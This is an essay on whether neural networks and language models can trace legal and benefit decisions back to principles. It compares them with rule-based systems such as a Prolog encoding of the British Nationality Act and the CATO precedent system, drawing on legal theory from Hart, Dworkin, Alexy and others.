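# Can neural networks trace legal and policy decisions back to principles?

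## The argument against neural decision-makers, and the systems it compares

When a public authority refuses a claim for a benefit, the claimant can ask why. A good answer names a rule, identifies the facts that bring the case under it, and shows that refusal follows. Researchers in AI and law have long asked whether a computer system could give such an answer. Programs that store legal rules as explicit statements seem well suited to it. Neural networks, the models behind most of today's artificial intelligence, instead compute with numbers learned from examples, and several writers in the field have argued that they cannot give such an answer. If these writers are right, that is a strong reason not to let a neural network decide who gets a benefit.

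Whether a decision can be traced to legal principles can matter greatly to people claiming public benefits. California runs the US food-assistance programme under the name CalFresh, and its counties must send a Notice of Action explaining the legal basis whenever they approve, deny, reduce or end someone's benefits. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2025) notes that this notice is often the only justification visible outside the agency, because the process inside may be automated or otherwise opaque. Claimants who want to appeal therefore have little other information about why the decision was made.

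### A benefit with six conditions

Real benefit rules run to many chapters, so some of the research uses a small invented scheme. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, described a payment to pensioners towards the cost of visiting a spouse in hospital. A claimant qualifies only by meeting all six of these conditions:

1. being of pensionable age (60 for a woman, 65 for a man);
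2. having paid contributions in four of the last five relevant years;
3. being the patient's spouse;
4. not being absent from the UK;
5. having capital resources of no more than £3,000;
6. living within a certain distance of the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, or beyond that distance if the patient is an out-patient.

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated Bench-Capon's experiments with newer tools. They set the distance at 50 miles and wrote the whole rule in logic, as a conjunction of the six conditions. With $E$ for entitlement, $d$ for the distance in miles, $\wedge$ for "and" and $\vee$ for "or", it comes to this:

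$$E \leftrightarrow (C_1 \wedge C_2 \wedge \dots \wedge C_6)$$

$$C_6 \leftrightarrow (\text{in-patient} \wedge d < 50) \vee (\text{out-patient} \wedge d \geq 50)$$

The sixth condition looks odd as social policy. Bench-Capon included it because the effect of distance reverses depending on the value of another fact, and he thought legal rules often work this way.

Suppose a woman of 62 applies. She has paid four of her five contributions, is the patient's wife, lives in the UK and has £2,100 in savings. Her husband attends a hospital 20 miles from her home as an out-patient. She meets five conditions but fails the sixth, the distance rule for out-patients. The authority should refuse her because of that rule and two facts about her case, her husband's out-patient status and the distance to the hospital.

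### How each system would decide the claim

A symbolic system is a program that holds its rules as explicit statements and draws conclusions from them by logical inference. Someone who understands the scheme writes the six conditions in a formal language, an official enters the woman's facts, and the program tests each condition in turn. The facts "out-patient" and "20" satisfy neither alternative in the sixth condition, so the program returns a refusal. It can also produce a proof trace, which lists the statements and facts it used. The same facts always give the same result. The approach is old but still being developed. *XAI-LAW* (2026) describes a logic-programming system that computes several plausible decisions in a case, each with an explanation, for a judge to review.

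Aikenhead (1996), in *The Uses and Abuses of Neural Networks in Law*, pointed out that the builders of a rule-based system must code every rule by hand, debug the result and start again when the law changes. He also reported that experts in grey areas often reach a conclusion first and fit it to their rules afterwards, which suggests that the rules leave out some of what the experts know. Translating even a clear rule into a formula can change its meaning. The formula that Steging and colleagues give for the fifth condition requires resources below £3,000, so a program built on it would always reject a claimant with exactly £3,000, whom their English wording admits.

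With a neural network, nobody writes the conditions down. The network consists of simple units, called nodes, in layers. The smallest one in Bench-Capon's experiments had 64 input nodes, 12 nodes in a middle layer and one output node. Twelve of the inputs carried the facts that matter, such as age and distance, and the other 52 carried irrelevant "noise", which he added to see whether it would do harm. Each node multiplies the numbers that reach it by weights, adds them up together with a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. In the version that Steging and colleagues used, the function is the sigmoid $\sigma$, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

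$$h_j = \sigma\Big(b_j + \sum_{i=1}^{64} w_{ji}x_i\Big), \qquad y = \sigma\Big(c + \sum_{j=1}^{12} v_j h_j\Big)$$

Here the $x_i$ are the inputs, the $h_j$ are the values in the middle layer, and $y$ is the output, where 1 means entitlement and 0 means refusal. Training sets the weights using 2,400 example cases. The software repeatedly runs a case through the network, compares the output with the known outcome, and adjusts the weights and biases to reduce the error.

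This small network has 780 weights and 13 biases. If it gave the woman's claim an output of 0.04, anyone could print all 793 numbers and check the calculation. The usual complaint that a network is a "black box" is therefore about missing reasons rather than secrecy. None of those numbers is the distance rule, and an output of 0.04 is not a reason for the decision. The network may still have learned what Steging and colleagues call the rationale, which is the knowledge structure, such as a rule, that can justify the decisions. They designed their experiments to test whether it had.

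The method is attractive because it needs only decided cases, not someone who can state the law. Bench-Capon was interested in open texture, the property of legal terms whose application to new cases is not settled in advance. Hand-written rules work badly for such terms, and in the early 1990s it was fashionable to hope that neural networks could deal with them.

Language models are much larger networks that work on text. *Justifiable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes their aim as learning the probabilities of word sequences. Given the six conditions and the woman's facts in writing, a language model computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The result might well be "The claim fails because the patient is an out-patient and the claimant lives less than 50 miles from the hospital." This is the kind of answer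 the woman wanted, but the model produced it by the same sort of arithmetic as the 0.04, with billions of weights. Because the model normally picks words partly by chance, a second run on the same claim can produce a different answer.

### Three ways to use a network

The argument against neural decision-makers applies differently to different uses, and people who discuss it do not always say which use they mean.

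A network can work as a classifier, which attaches a label or score to a case without giving reasons. The small benefit network is a classifier. Zeleznikow (2023), in *The benefits and dangers of using machine learning*, finds that machine learning has supported legal decisions mainly in crime detection, finance and sentencing. Scores and labels suit such work.

A language model can also write the reasons for a decision, whether it decides the case itself or only drafts the letter after a rule-based program has decided. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) examines the second arrangement and finds that a true explanation can still mislead applicants about what they need to change. In one test case, a family applying for US public housing had assets above the limit and owned a suitable home, and either fact alone barred admission. The model's explanation mentioned only the assets.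 It was true and cited the correct regulation, but a family that acted on it would have been refused again because of the home. When a refusal had several reasons, 37 per cent of the explanations that gave at least one complete reason had this defect, because no change to the facts they cited could have altered the outcome. The strongest models avoided it in 92 to 99 per cent of such refusals.

The same failure can occur with the hospital benefit. Each of its conditions depends on different facts, so if a claimant fails two of them, a letter that names only one will mislead her about what to change. In these cases, though, the decision has a fully traceable ground, and the neural network only communicates that ground to the claimant.

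Finally, a model can advise an official who takes the decision. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes proposals to use language models as legal decision assistants, and even as decision-makers, in courts and administration. It also argues that a decision must be an exercise of the decision-maker's own judgment, and an adviser can erode that without anyone intending it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, point to a career incentive to accept the machine's answer, because an official who overrides it and turns out to be wrong will take the blame personally. If she accepts the answer and then writes her own reasons, the file will contain a respectable legal justification that had little to do with the outcome.

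### The argument in five steps

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. A public decision must be justified by reasons that lead from authorised principles, through their application to the facts, to the outcome.
2. Those reasons must be the operative ones, that is, the considerations that actually produced the decision.
3. Symbolic systems can supply such reasons.
4. Neural networks cannot.
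5. So neural networks should not make such decisions.

"Principle" here covers statutory rules, the holdings of precedents and more general legal principles, so the 50-mile rule counts as one. "Application" covers everything that connects the principle to the particular case, including interpretation and weighing considerations against each other.

Step 1 is the least contested. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (2025) makes the typical claim that courts may not simply choose outcomes on intuition or moral preference, and must reach decisions that others can trace to statutes, interpretations and precedents.

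Step 2 requires much more. Suppose a network refuses the woman of 62 because its weights happen to lower the score of anyone under 65, man or woman. The refusal is correct, and a sound justification for it exists, since she fails the distance rule. But that justification played no part in producing the outcome. Step 2 concerns only whether the justification produced the outcome, not whether the outcome is right or a good justification is available. The distinction matters because this network would also refuse a woman of 62 who is in the same position except that her husband is an in-patient at the same hospital, even though she is entitled to the benefit.

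Lawyers disagree about whether the law requires this much. Sarid and Ben-Zvi (2023) hold that administrative law is concerned with the reasons that the decision-maker "actually considered". *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, which quotes them, takes the opposite view. If a sound justification is enough, regardless of who or what produced the outcome, then step 2 fails, and a language model that reliably writes sound justifications might satisfy the law.

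Step 3 is not strictly needed, because step 5 follows from steps 1, 2 and 4. But it gives some assurance that the standard is reasonable, since at least one kind of machine can meet it. Without that assurance, the argument might rule out every decision-maker, including humans. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) remarks that when a human examiner denies a disability claim, nobody can verify that the stated reasons reflect the thinking that led to the denial.

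### Who holds the view, and what "cannot" means

In 1993 Bench-Capon reported the complaint that neural networks gave "oracular pronouncements" without explanation. In image or speech recognition, he wrote, a correct answer is justification enough, but in law "the performance must also be justified". He returned to the subject in *The Need for Good Old Fashioned AI and Law* (2021), this time criticizing learning algorithms in general. One of his examples was a program that predicted rulings of the European Court of Human Rights with 79 per cent accuracy. Its explanations were lists of frequent words, and Bench-Capon doubted that the Court would find a list including "court", "applicant" and "January" a persuasive argument.

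The argument is harder to state for language models than for that example, because they explain their decisions in fluent legal prose. Step 4 now has to mean that nobody can show these reasons are sound and actually produced the decision. In *Toward a Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Structure and Process International Tax Law*, a doctoral project at the London School of Economics, Hude argues that language models are opaque and can give different outputs for the same input, whereas one can trace a logic-based system's decision back to its source. Hude still proposes using a language model, but only where the written rules do not settle the question. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which language models handle language flexibly and logic-based systems reason in a way that can be audited, and also tries to combine the two.

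These writers mean different things by "cannot". Hude calls the limitations "not incidental but inherent" in how language models work. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, writing for a general audience, imagine a loan refusal that nobody can explain "even in principle", but they claim only that understanding actual neural networks may be nearly impossible. Bench-Capon says only that there is "not yet" a real alternative to the older methods. Aikenhead thought the answer depended on one's theory of law. He thought a network could satisfy someone who believes a decision is justified because similar cases came out the same way, but called it an open question whether it could satisfy anyone who wants more.

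Reading step 4 as a claim about what is impossible in principle requires an argument, and it is not clear that one has been given. Hude's ground for it is that the processing runs through billions of parameters rather than explicit rules. This shows that the reasons are not written down anywhere in the model, but not that no one could ever recover them. Research on recovering them is young, and *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* describes the techniques as giving limited insight into large models so far. "Not achieved so far" is therefore the easier reading to defend. It makes step 4 a claim about the present evidence, which may differ between a network of 793 numbers and one of many billions, and makes step 5 a provisional rule that better evidence could lift.

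## What a chain of reasons back to principles contains

Step 1 of the argument requires reasons that lead from a principle, through its application, to an outcome. A refusal letter that cites the distance rule seems to meet that requirement. Legal theorists who have analyzed such justifications find more in them than a rule and a result, but disagree about what else they contain.

### The legal syllogism

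The standard model is the legal syllogism, which combines a general rule with the facts of a case. For the woman of 62 it runs like this:

1. Anyone whose spouse is an out-patient, and who lives less than 50 miles from the hospital, has no right to the benefit.
2. This claimant's husband is an out-patient, and she lives 20 miles from the hospital.
3. Therefore she has no right to the benefit.

In symbols, with $F$ for the facts that trigger the rule, $G$ for the legal consequence and $a$ for the claimant:

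$$\forall x\,(F(x) \rightarrow G(x)),\quad F(a)\quad\therefore\quad G(a)$$

In *On the Legal Syllogism*, Duarte d'Almeida (2019) argues against this model but counts H. L. A. Hart, Neil MacCormick and Robert Alexy among its many defenders. They offered it as a standard for justifying decisions, not as a description of how judges think. Hart wrote that the issue was the standards judges respect in justifying their decisions, "however reached". Under this model, a judge may begin with a hunch and work backwards, as long as her published reasons form a valid argument from the law and the facts.

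The syllogism therefore doesn't support step 2, the demand for operative reasons. A lawyer can accept the whole model and still think that what went on in the judge's head is irrelevant.

### Defending the premises

A valid argument can start from false premises, so the Polish legal theorist Jerzy Wróblewski distinguished two kinds of justification. A decision has internal justification if it follows from its premises, and external justification if the premises have adequate support. If the official misreads 200 miles as 20, her refusal has internal justification but is still wrong, because it relies on a false premise.

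MacCormick held that legal justification must always be partly deductive and can be entirely deductive when nobody disputes the rule, the facts or how the facts fit the rule. Some theorists have concluded that internal justification is enough in easy cases. Rodríguez (2025), in *Legal Adjudication, Material Correctness, and Moral Objectivity*, calls this a mistake caused by an ambiguity in the word "justification". Relying on internal justification alone can fail because the official who misread the distance will also think she has an easy case.

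Alexy showed how to bring some of the external justification into the open, by adding intermediate premises between the rule and the facts. Take a man whose wife is an out-patient and who meets the other five conditions. His home is 47 miles from the hospital in a straight line and 53 miles away by road. The scheme does not specify how to measure. One official reasons as follows:

1. Anyone whose spouse is an out-patient, and who lives less than 50 miles from the hospital, has no right to the benefit.
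2. Anyone whose home is less than 50 miles away in a straight line lives less than 50 miles from the hospital.
3. This claimant's wife is an out-patient, and his home is 47 miles away in a straight line.
4. Therefore he has no right to the benefit.

Her colleague measures by road and grants the claim. Both officials cite the sixth condition, agree on every fact and reason validly. They differ only over line 2, so a letter that gave just the condition and the result would leave out the link that decided the case. The manner of application therefore needs its own place in the chain and its own defence. The first official might argue that straight lines are easy to check, and her colleague might answer that the benefit helps with travel costs and people travel by road.

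### Words that leave cases open

Gaps like this occur even in carefully drafted rules. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart thought that rules have a core of clear applications surrounded by a "penumbra" of uncertain ones, a feature of legal language he later called "open texture". An official who turns away a child on roller skates needs the further premise that roller skates count as vehicles for the purpose of this rule, and that premise can't be found in a dictionary.

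The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller doubted that a rule's words settle even the core cases. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, his reply to Hart, Fuller (1958) asked about a military truck in perfect working order that people want to set up in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller thought nobody could know whether the rule covered it without asking what the rule was for. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, reads Fuller as holding that the words of a rule never determine an outcome by themselves. If Fuller was right, every application of a rule depends on a premise about its purpose, though in most cases nobody states it. On Hart's view, only the uncertain cases need an extra premise.

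Past decisions do not remove the difficulty. Suppose every case so far has concerned something with four wheels that travels on land and can carry a person. Pomona College's course notes *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* point out that using those features as the test would ban wheelchairs from the park and let helicopters land there. Any system that learns the law from decided cases risks adopting a test like this, which fits every past case but makes no sense as a park rule. Hart replied to critics who pressed such examples that they exaggerated how much of the law is unclear, and a scheme built on ages and cash limits does leave less room for doubt than the word "vehicle".

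### Principles that have weight

Ronald Dworkin thought the problem went beyond unclear words. In *The Model of Rules* (Dworkin, 1967), he argued that judges also rely on principles, a term he used more narrowly than step 1 does. In his sense, a rule settles the matter if it applies, whereas a principle counts in favour of an outcome but can be outweighed. The University of Groningen's *Dworkin on rules and principles* gives two examples from inheritance law. "A will is invalid unless signed by three witnesses" is a rule, so a will with only two witnesses' signatures fails. "No man may profit from his own wrong" is a principle, and it does not always decide the outcome. In many legal systems, for example, a person who trespasses across a neighbour's land for long enough can acquire a right to cross it.

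Dworkin's best-known example is *Riggs v. Palmer*, which a New York court decided in 1889. A young man murdered his grandfather, who had named him in his will, and then claimed the inheritance. The will was valid, and the statute on wills made no exception for murderers. The court still refused him the estate, on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrongdoing. As Pomona College's *Hart on Judicial Interpretation* notes, that principle was not part of the statute.

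A syllogism with the statute as its first premise awards the murderer the estate. Its logic is sound, its facts are true, and it leads back to an authorised rule. So a chain of reasons can reach a legal rule and still justify the wrong outcome if it omits a consideration that should have defeated the rule. This syllogism omits the premise that the principle outweighs the statute's literal terms in this case.

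Such a premise can be written down. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) describes a way to represent a precedent as three rules. One favours the plaintiff, one favours the defendant, and a priority rule settles which prevails. For *Riggs*, the priority rule would put the principle above the statute on wills. This records which consideration won, but not why it deserved to win, which is a matter for external justification.

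Dworkin's view has had critics from the start. Christie (1968), in *The Model of Principles*, attacked both the division between rules and principles and Dworkin's conclusion that principles leave judges no discretion. Timothy Endicott, in *Are there any rules?*, uses *Riggs* itself to argue that people can disagree deeply about how to apply the law even if the law is a system of rules. This dispute is about what law consists of, and whoever is right, the New York court owed the grandson a reason for not giving effect to the will, which it could not have given by citing the statute.

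### Whether a provision applies

Duarte d'Almeida objects to the syllogism on the ground that courts often apply a provision without relying on any general rule about when it applies. His main example is *R v Luffe*, an English case of 1807. Two justices of the peace had declared Luffe the father of Mary Taylor's child under a statute about any "single woman" who had a child outside marriage whom the parish might have to support. Luffe argued that the statute did not cover him because Mary Taylor was married to another man. The court held that it did. Lord Ellenborough reasoned from the Act's general purpose of protecting parishes from the cost of children born outside marriage.

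Defenders of the syllogism could delete "single" from the rule, or add a premise that a married woman counts as single. Duarte d'Almeida replies that the court did neither. It asked whether the provision applied in this case, and had no need to work out every case in which it would apply. He accepts that the decision committed the court to treating relevantly similar cases alike, but not to any exact view of which similarities were relevant. He proposes a different chain, which in simplified form runs as follows:

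1. A judge who has to decide a case ought to take whatever action counts as applying the provision that applies to it.
2. This judge has to decide this case.
3. This provision applies to this case.
4. This action counts as applying the provision to this case.
5. Therefore the judge ought to take this action.

Line 4 fills a gap in the older model. Saying that a claimant has no right to a benefit describes her legal position, but does not by itself imply that the authority ought to reject her claim. Line 3 is usually the difficult step. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) lists some of what it can involve. The judge has to find the version of the law in force when the events occurred, check whether a special statute displaces a general one, and respect the ranking of treaties, constitutions and ordinary legislation. She has to rule even if the law is unclear.

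Alexy could answer that the *Luffe* court left part of its justification unstated. The choice between the two models affects how much to ask of any decision-maker. On Alexy's model, the official who measures in straight lines must commit herself to that method, and the next claimant can hold her to it. Duarte d'Almeida's model requires only that she give a reason why the provision covers this man. If he is right, a neural network cannot be faulted for failing to offer a general rule for every step, because good courts do not always offer one either. It would still have to give some reason why the provision applies.

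### Explanation, justification and motive

None of these models deals with where a decision came from. To explain that, philosophers distinguish two kinds of reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* defines normative reasons, roughly, as those that favour an action according to a well-informed and impartial observer. Motivating reasons are those that the person acting takes to favour the action and that guide her. Sarid and Ben-Zvi's *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State* gives the example of a lactose-intolerant woman who declines a piece of cake because she wrongly believes that it contains milk. She has a motivating reason to decline but no normative one. A description of the neurons that fired as she declined would be a causal explanation containing neither kind of reason.

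An official could refuse the 62-year-old woman's claim in different ways that test these distinctions. In the simplest, the official checks the six conditions, sees that she fails the distance rule, refuses the claim for that reason and gives that reason in the letter. The outcome is correct, the justification is sound, and it is also the official's motivating reason.

Now suppose that the official, like the network that marked down everyone under 65, refuses the claim because of age, wrongly believing that women qualify only at 65. The outcome is still correct, but her reason is like the belief about the milk. If she states that reason honestly in the letter, the claimant can show that it is wrong, though the claimant will still be ineligible under the distance rule.

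In another version, an official refuses the claim because she found the claimant rude. A colleague then reads the file, notices the distance rule and drafts a letter that could match the one in the simplest version word for word. The letter is a complete justification for the refusal. If the authority presents it as an account of why the official refused, it is false, and even a careful reader could not tell that from the letter.

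Finally, a scientist might trace the official's decision through every relevant event in her brain. Like a printout of the small benefit network's numbers, this account could be complete and true, and explain the decision, without giving any reason for or against refusing the claim. A claimant can therefore get all the transparency he demands and still have no reasons to dispute.

The dislike in the third version also shows that the operative reasons in step 2 include more than motivating reasons. The official might never have thought that rudeness was a ground for refusal, but it still influenced her decision. Likewise, one can ask which considerations drove a network's output without assuming that the network regards any consideration as counting in favour of anything.

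### Whether motives matter

Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue that administrative law requires motivating reasons, which people can usually give, rather than an account of brain processes. They therefore reject what they call the universal inscrutability argument, which some scholars use to defend opaque algorithms. According to that argument, human brains are opaque too. Nobody can trace an official's decision through her neurons, and the law has never required it.

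They cite *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the US Supreme Court reviewed a decision to restore a citizenship question to the census. On their reading, the Court asked what the Secretary of Commerce had actually found convincing, not whether good reasons for the question existed. They also quote the English judge Henry LJ, who said that a duty to give reasons "concentrates the mind" and so makes a sound decision more likely. That benefit is lost if somebody else works out the reasons afterwards.

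Their argument covers only algorithms whose predictions nobody can independently verify on receiving them, such as a score for the risk that a person on bail will reoffend. It excludes facial recognition, because a person can compare the faces, and models whose workings people can interpret. They write that the remaining algorithms "do not reveal their motivating reasons at all".

They also would not accept an account of how the system was built. They imagine an administrator who refuses a benefit and, when the claimant asks why, explains only who appointed her, under which law, and how carefully she avoids bias. Even if all of this is true, the claimant still does not know why the benefit was refused. They think an agency is in a stronger position if a statute expressly allows it to use an algorithm, because the official can then connect her reliance on the score to a legal duty. They still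 regard the loss of individual reasons as a drawback, but think better predictions may often justify it.

In *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* (*Internet Policy Review*, 2025), Jacob Livingston Slosser and Henrik Palmer Olsen of the University of Copenhagen reply to Sarid and Ben-Zvi, whom they take to claim that a model has no motivations and so cannot give justifying reasons. Slosser and Olsen's main point, that justification does not depend on motivation, applies both to this claim and to the weaker one that a model's reasons stay hidden. An official's decision can be legally justified even if her motives are arbitrary, so they judge the decision by the quality of the reasons. If any motivation matters, they add, it is the institution's, and an official who has to defend a decision should reconstruct the institution's reasons rather than report her own.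 They suggest evaluating a model's explanations with something like a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine's answers from a person's.

Each position depends on assumptions its supporters must defend. Sarid and Ben-Zvi must assume that officials generally know their own reasons and report them truthfully. They admit that people sometimes give false reasons, but treat these as errors in particular cases, which courts can investigate when there are signs of bad faith. They also say that courts look for "official" motivating reasons, presented in the form that administrative law requires. The more freely an agency can write that official account after the decision, the closer their position comes to their opponents'.

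They must also assume that a model's considerations will stay hidden. They exempt models that people can interpret, so their objection would no longer apply if researchers learned to recover those considerations reliably.

Slosser and Olsen can fairly say that the woman of 62 loses nothing when a colleague writes the letter, because the distance rule bars her whatever anyone thought of her manners. But their argument depends on the rule allowing only one answer in her case. For the man who lives 47 miles away in a straight line and 53 by road, an official could write a respectable letter for either outcome. If she measures by road for people she likes and in a straight line for everyone else, each letter will pass any test of its quality. Slosser and Olsen do call for institutions robust enough to resist explanations that are persuasive but false. To catch this official, an institution would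 have to compare her decisions across many files, because no single letter would reveal the favoritism.

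## How a symbolic system shows its reasoning, and where the trace stops

An official could measure distance by road for people she likes and in a straight line for everyone else, and never mention it in her letters. A program would apply one method to every claimant and record which one it used. Step 3 of the argument, that symbolic systems can supply the operative reasons for their decisions, relies on such records.

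### A statute written as logic

In the summer of 1983 Fariba Sadri, a student at Imperial College London, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logical rules. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot et al., 1986) describes how Sadri and colleagues ran part of the translation in Prolog, a language in which programmers state rules and the computer searches for conclusions that follow from them. The working version had about 150 rules, and they estimated the complete Act would need about 500.

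Section 1(1) of the Act covers people born in the United Kingdom on or after the day the Act came into force, 1 January 1983. Such a person is a British citizen if, at the time of birth, either parent was a British citizen or had settled in the country. In slightly simplified notation, the rule for this section is:

$$\text{Acquires}(x, y, 1.1) \leftarrow \text{BornInUK}(x) \wedge \text{BornOn}(x, y) \wedge y \geq c \wedge \text{QualifyingParent}(x, y)$$

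The arrow means "if", $x$ is a person, $y$ is a date and $c$ is the day the Act came into force. The "1.1" records the section under which the person became a citizen, because later sections depend on it. Further rules define a qualifying parent. One covers parents who were citizens on date $y$, and another covers parents who had settled by then.

Prolog works backwards from a question. It looks for a rule whose conclusion would answer the question, then tries to establish each of the rule's conditions using other rules, stored facts or the user's answers. In the sample session that Sergot and colleagues print, the user wants to know whether Peter, born on 3 May 1983, was a citizen on 16 January 1984. When the program prompts for the name of Peter's father, the user can type "why" to see the rules that make the answer relevant. After the program confirms that Peter was a citizen, the user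 can type "how" to see the rule that led to the conclusion and the four findings that satisfied it, including that Peter acquired citizenship at birth under section 1(1). The user can ask "how" about that finding too, and continue down to the facts they typed in.

This is a proof trace. It literally meets the demand in step 2, because the program computed its answer from the rules and facts in the trace. If someone deleted the rule about settled parents, the program could no longer reach any conclusion that relied on it.

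### The trace for a refusal

The hospital benefit is small enough to show a trace in full. For the woman of 62 whose husband is an out-patient 20 miles away, a program that tests every condition would produce something like this:

1. Pensionable age: she is 62, and the age for women is 60. Met.
2. Contributions: she paid them in four of the last five years. Met.
3. Spouse: she is the patient's wife. Met.
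4. Not absent from the UK: the file contains no evidence of absence. Met.
5. Capital: she has £2,100, and the limit is £3,000. Met.
6. Distance, in-patient alternative: her husband is not an in-patient. Failed.
7. Distance, out-patient alternative: her husband is an out-patient, but 20 miles is less than 50. Failed.
8. Both alternatives failed, so the distance condition failed.
9. Entitlement requires all six conditions. Claim refused.

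The trace gives the claimant the reason for the refusal and the facts behind it. She can check whether the hospital is 20 miles away and see that her savings and contributions did not count against her.

Lines 4 and 9 depend on an assumption that the trace does not show, which is that a statement is false when every way of proving it has failed. Prolog's use of this assumption is called negation as failure. The program therefore grants the benefit only when it can prove entitlement, and refuses it whenever its search finds no such proof. Sergot and colleagues consider the method safe where the legislation lists every case in which something holds. Suppose that another regulation also paid spouses who have to escort an out-patient to hospital, but nobody had encoded it. The program would refuse these people, and the trace would not show the omission.

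The order of testing also matters, because Prolog normally abandons a rule at the first condition that fails. If the woman had £4,000 in savings, the program would stop at the capital limit and never reach the distance rule. Its trace would omit a ground of refusal, as some of the explanations that Arunkumar V tested did. Programmers can prevent this, for example with the method that Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues (2026) propose in *A decision-support system applied to Law*. The method finds an unmet condition, removes it from the rule together with anything that depends on it, and tests what remains. It repeats this until the remaining rule is satisfied, by which point it has collected all the unmet conditions.

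### Arguing from precedents

When the law comes mostly from past decisions, there may be no list of conditions to test. In the 1980s Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland built HYPO, a program that argued about trade secrets by comparing a new dispute with earlier ones. Its successor CATO, which Vincent Aleven developed with Ashley to teach law students, described each case by its factors, which are typical patterns of facts that give a reason to find for one side. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) lists CATO's 26 factors, 13 for each side. For example, one factor favours the plaintiff if he took security measures, and another favours the defendant if anyone could discover the secret by taking the product apart.

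Bench-Capon works through an example with two precedents and a new case, in which a company accuses a rival of stealing its secret:

| Case | Winner | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deceived* | Plaintiff | Security measures; defendant used deception | Plaintiff told outsiders; information available elsewhere |
| *NoMeasures* | Defendant | Defendant bribed an employee | Plaintiff told outsiders; information available elsewhere |
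| *Bribed* | Not yet decided | Security measures; defendant bribed an employee | Plaintiff told outsiders; product can be reverse engineered |

The argument has three stages. The plaintiff in *Bribed* first cites *Deceived*, which he says is similar because that plaintiff also took security measures and told outsiders. The defendant replies that nobody used deception this time and that the product can be reverse engineered. He also cites *NoMeasures*, where the plaintiff lost even though the defendant had bribed an employee. The plaintiff then answers that bribery is as improper as deception, that the information in *Deceived* was no better protected, since it was available elsewhere, and that the plaintiff in *NoMeasures* had taken no security measures.

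A lawyer would recognise this as an argument, and every part of it refers to a named precedent. It does not settle the case, though. Later researchers formalised precedents as rankings, in which the winner's factors together outweigh the loser's:

$$\{\text{security},\ \text{deception}\} \succ \{\text{told outsiders},\ \text{available elsewhere}\}$$

That is the ranking from *Deceived*. *NoMeasures* similarly ranks the defendant's two factors above bribery alone. A precedent binds the next court if deciding the other way would contradict such a ranking. *Bribed* has a combination of factors that neither precedent covers, so a judge could find for either party without contradicting those rankings. The program can set out the arguments for each side, but someone still has to decide which side's arguments are better.

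Bench-Capon notes that this matters less when the outcome is already known, because the outcome shows which argument succeeded. Researchers have therefore proposed running a factor-based system alongside a machine-learning model to explain the model's predictions. This use is doubtful by the standard of step 2, because the factor-based system would justify a result that the model had reached in some other way, like the colleague who finds the distance rule after an official has refused a claim out of dislike.

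### Rule-based systems in present use

Governments have used rule-based systems for administrative decisions since the 1980s. *Human-centred explanation of rule-based decision-making systems in the legal domain* (Zuurmond, Borg and colleagues, 2023) describes one at the Dutch Tax and Customs Administration. Staff there build tax applications with a tool called ALEF and write the rules in RegelSpraak, a restricted language that legal experts can read and a computer can execute.

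One of these applications calculates interest on tax. If a taxpayer asks why she has to pay it, an employee can call up the rule that applied, a link to the relevant law and the conditions her case met, such as an overdue payment. A diagram shows how the inputs led to the result. Zuurmond and colleagues had to build this explanation feature themselves, because tools like ALEF, despite their explicit rules, "often lack adequate explanation mechanisms".

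Another weakness is that in ordinary government software, the code for a tax rule may sit far from any reference to the statute. With Catala, a programming language from the French research institute Inria, programmers copy the text of the law into the file and write the code for each provision directly below it, so that a lawyer can compare the two. Catala also has its own way of writing a general rule followed by exceptions, since tax and benefit statutes often take that form.

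Bouche-Pillon and colleagues describe a system that advises police forces on whether they may process or share personal data. One of its sources is Article 10 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive, which covers sensitive data such as health records and political opinions. The police may process such data only if doing so is strictly necessary and they put safeguards in place. They must also meet at least one further condition, for example that a law authorises the processing or that it protects someone's vital interests.

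For each article, the system has one rule that tests whether the article applies and another that tests whether the situation complies with it. It then combines the results. For instance, if all the rules that the situation satisfies are permissions, the processing is permitted, and the user sees the legal sources of those rules as the justification. The tests so far are only proofs of concept, so they do not show how well the system would work with a large body of law and real police files.

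### The encoder's reading

All these traces end at rules that somebody wrote. Before the program can apply a statute, a person has to decide what the statute means and write that meaning as code. A trace can identify the section a rule came from, but it contains no argument that the rule interprets that section correctly.

The Nationality Act treats a newborn baby found abandoned in the UK as the child of a qualifying parent unless someone shows the contrary. Sergot and colleagues found that an obvious encoding of this provision gives the opposite result. If the program cannot identify the parents, it fails to prove that either qualifies. Negation as failure then leads it to conclude that neither does, so it denies citizenship in the case the provision was meant to cover. They noticed the mistake and rewrote the rule, but the uncorrected program would have produced a valid trace for every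 wrong refusal.

Other choices had no clear right answer. The Act did not specify when an abandoned baby becomes a citizen, so the team chose the day someone finds the baby, partly because the date of birth may be unknown. A computer can check whether a conclusion follows from the rules, but the team acknowledged that "there is no correspondingly rigorous way to justify the axioms themselves". Sadri did the encoding without expert legal help, and the team refined it by trial and error.

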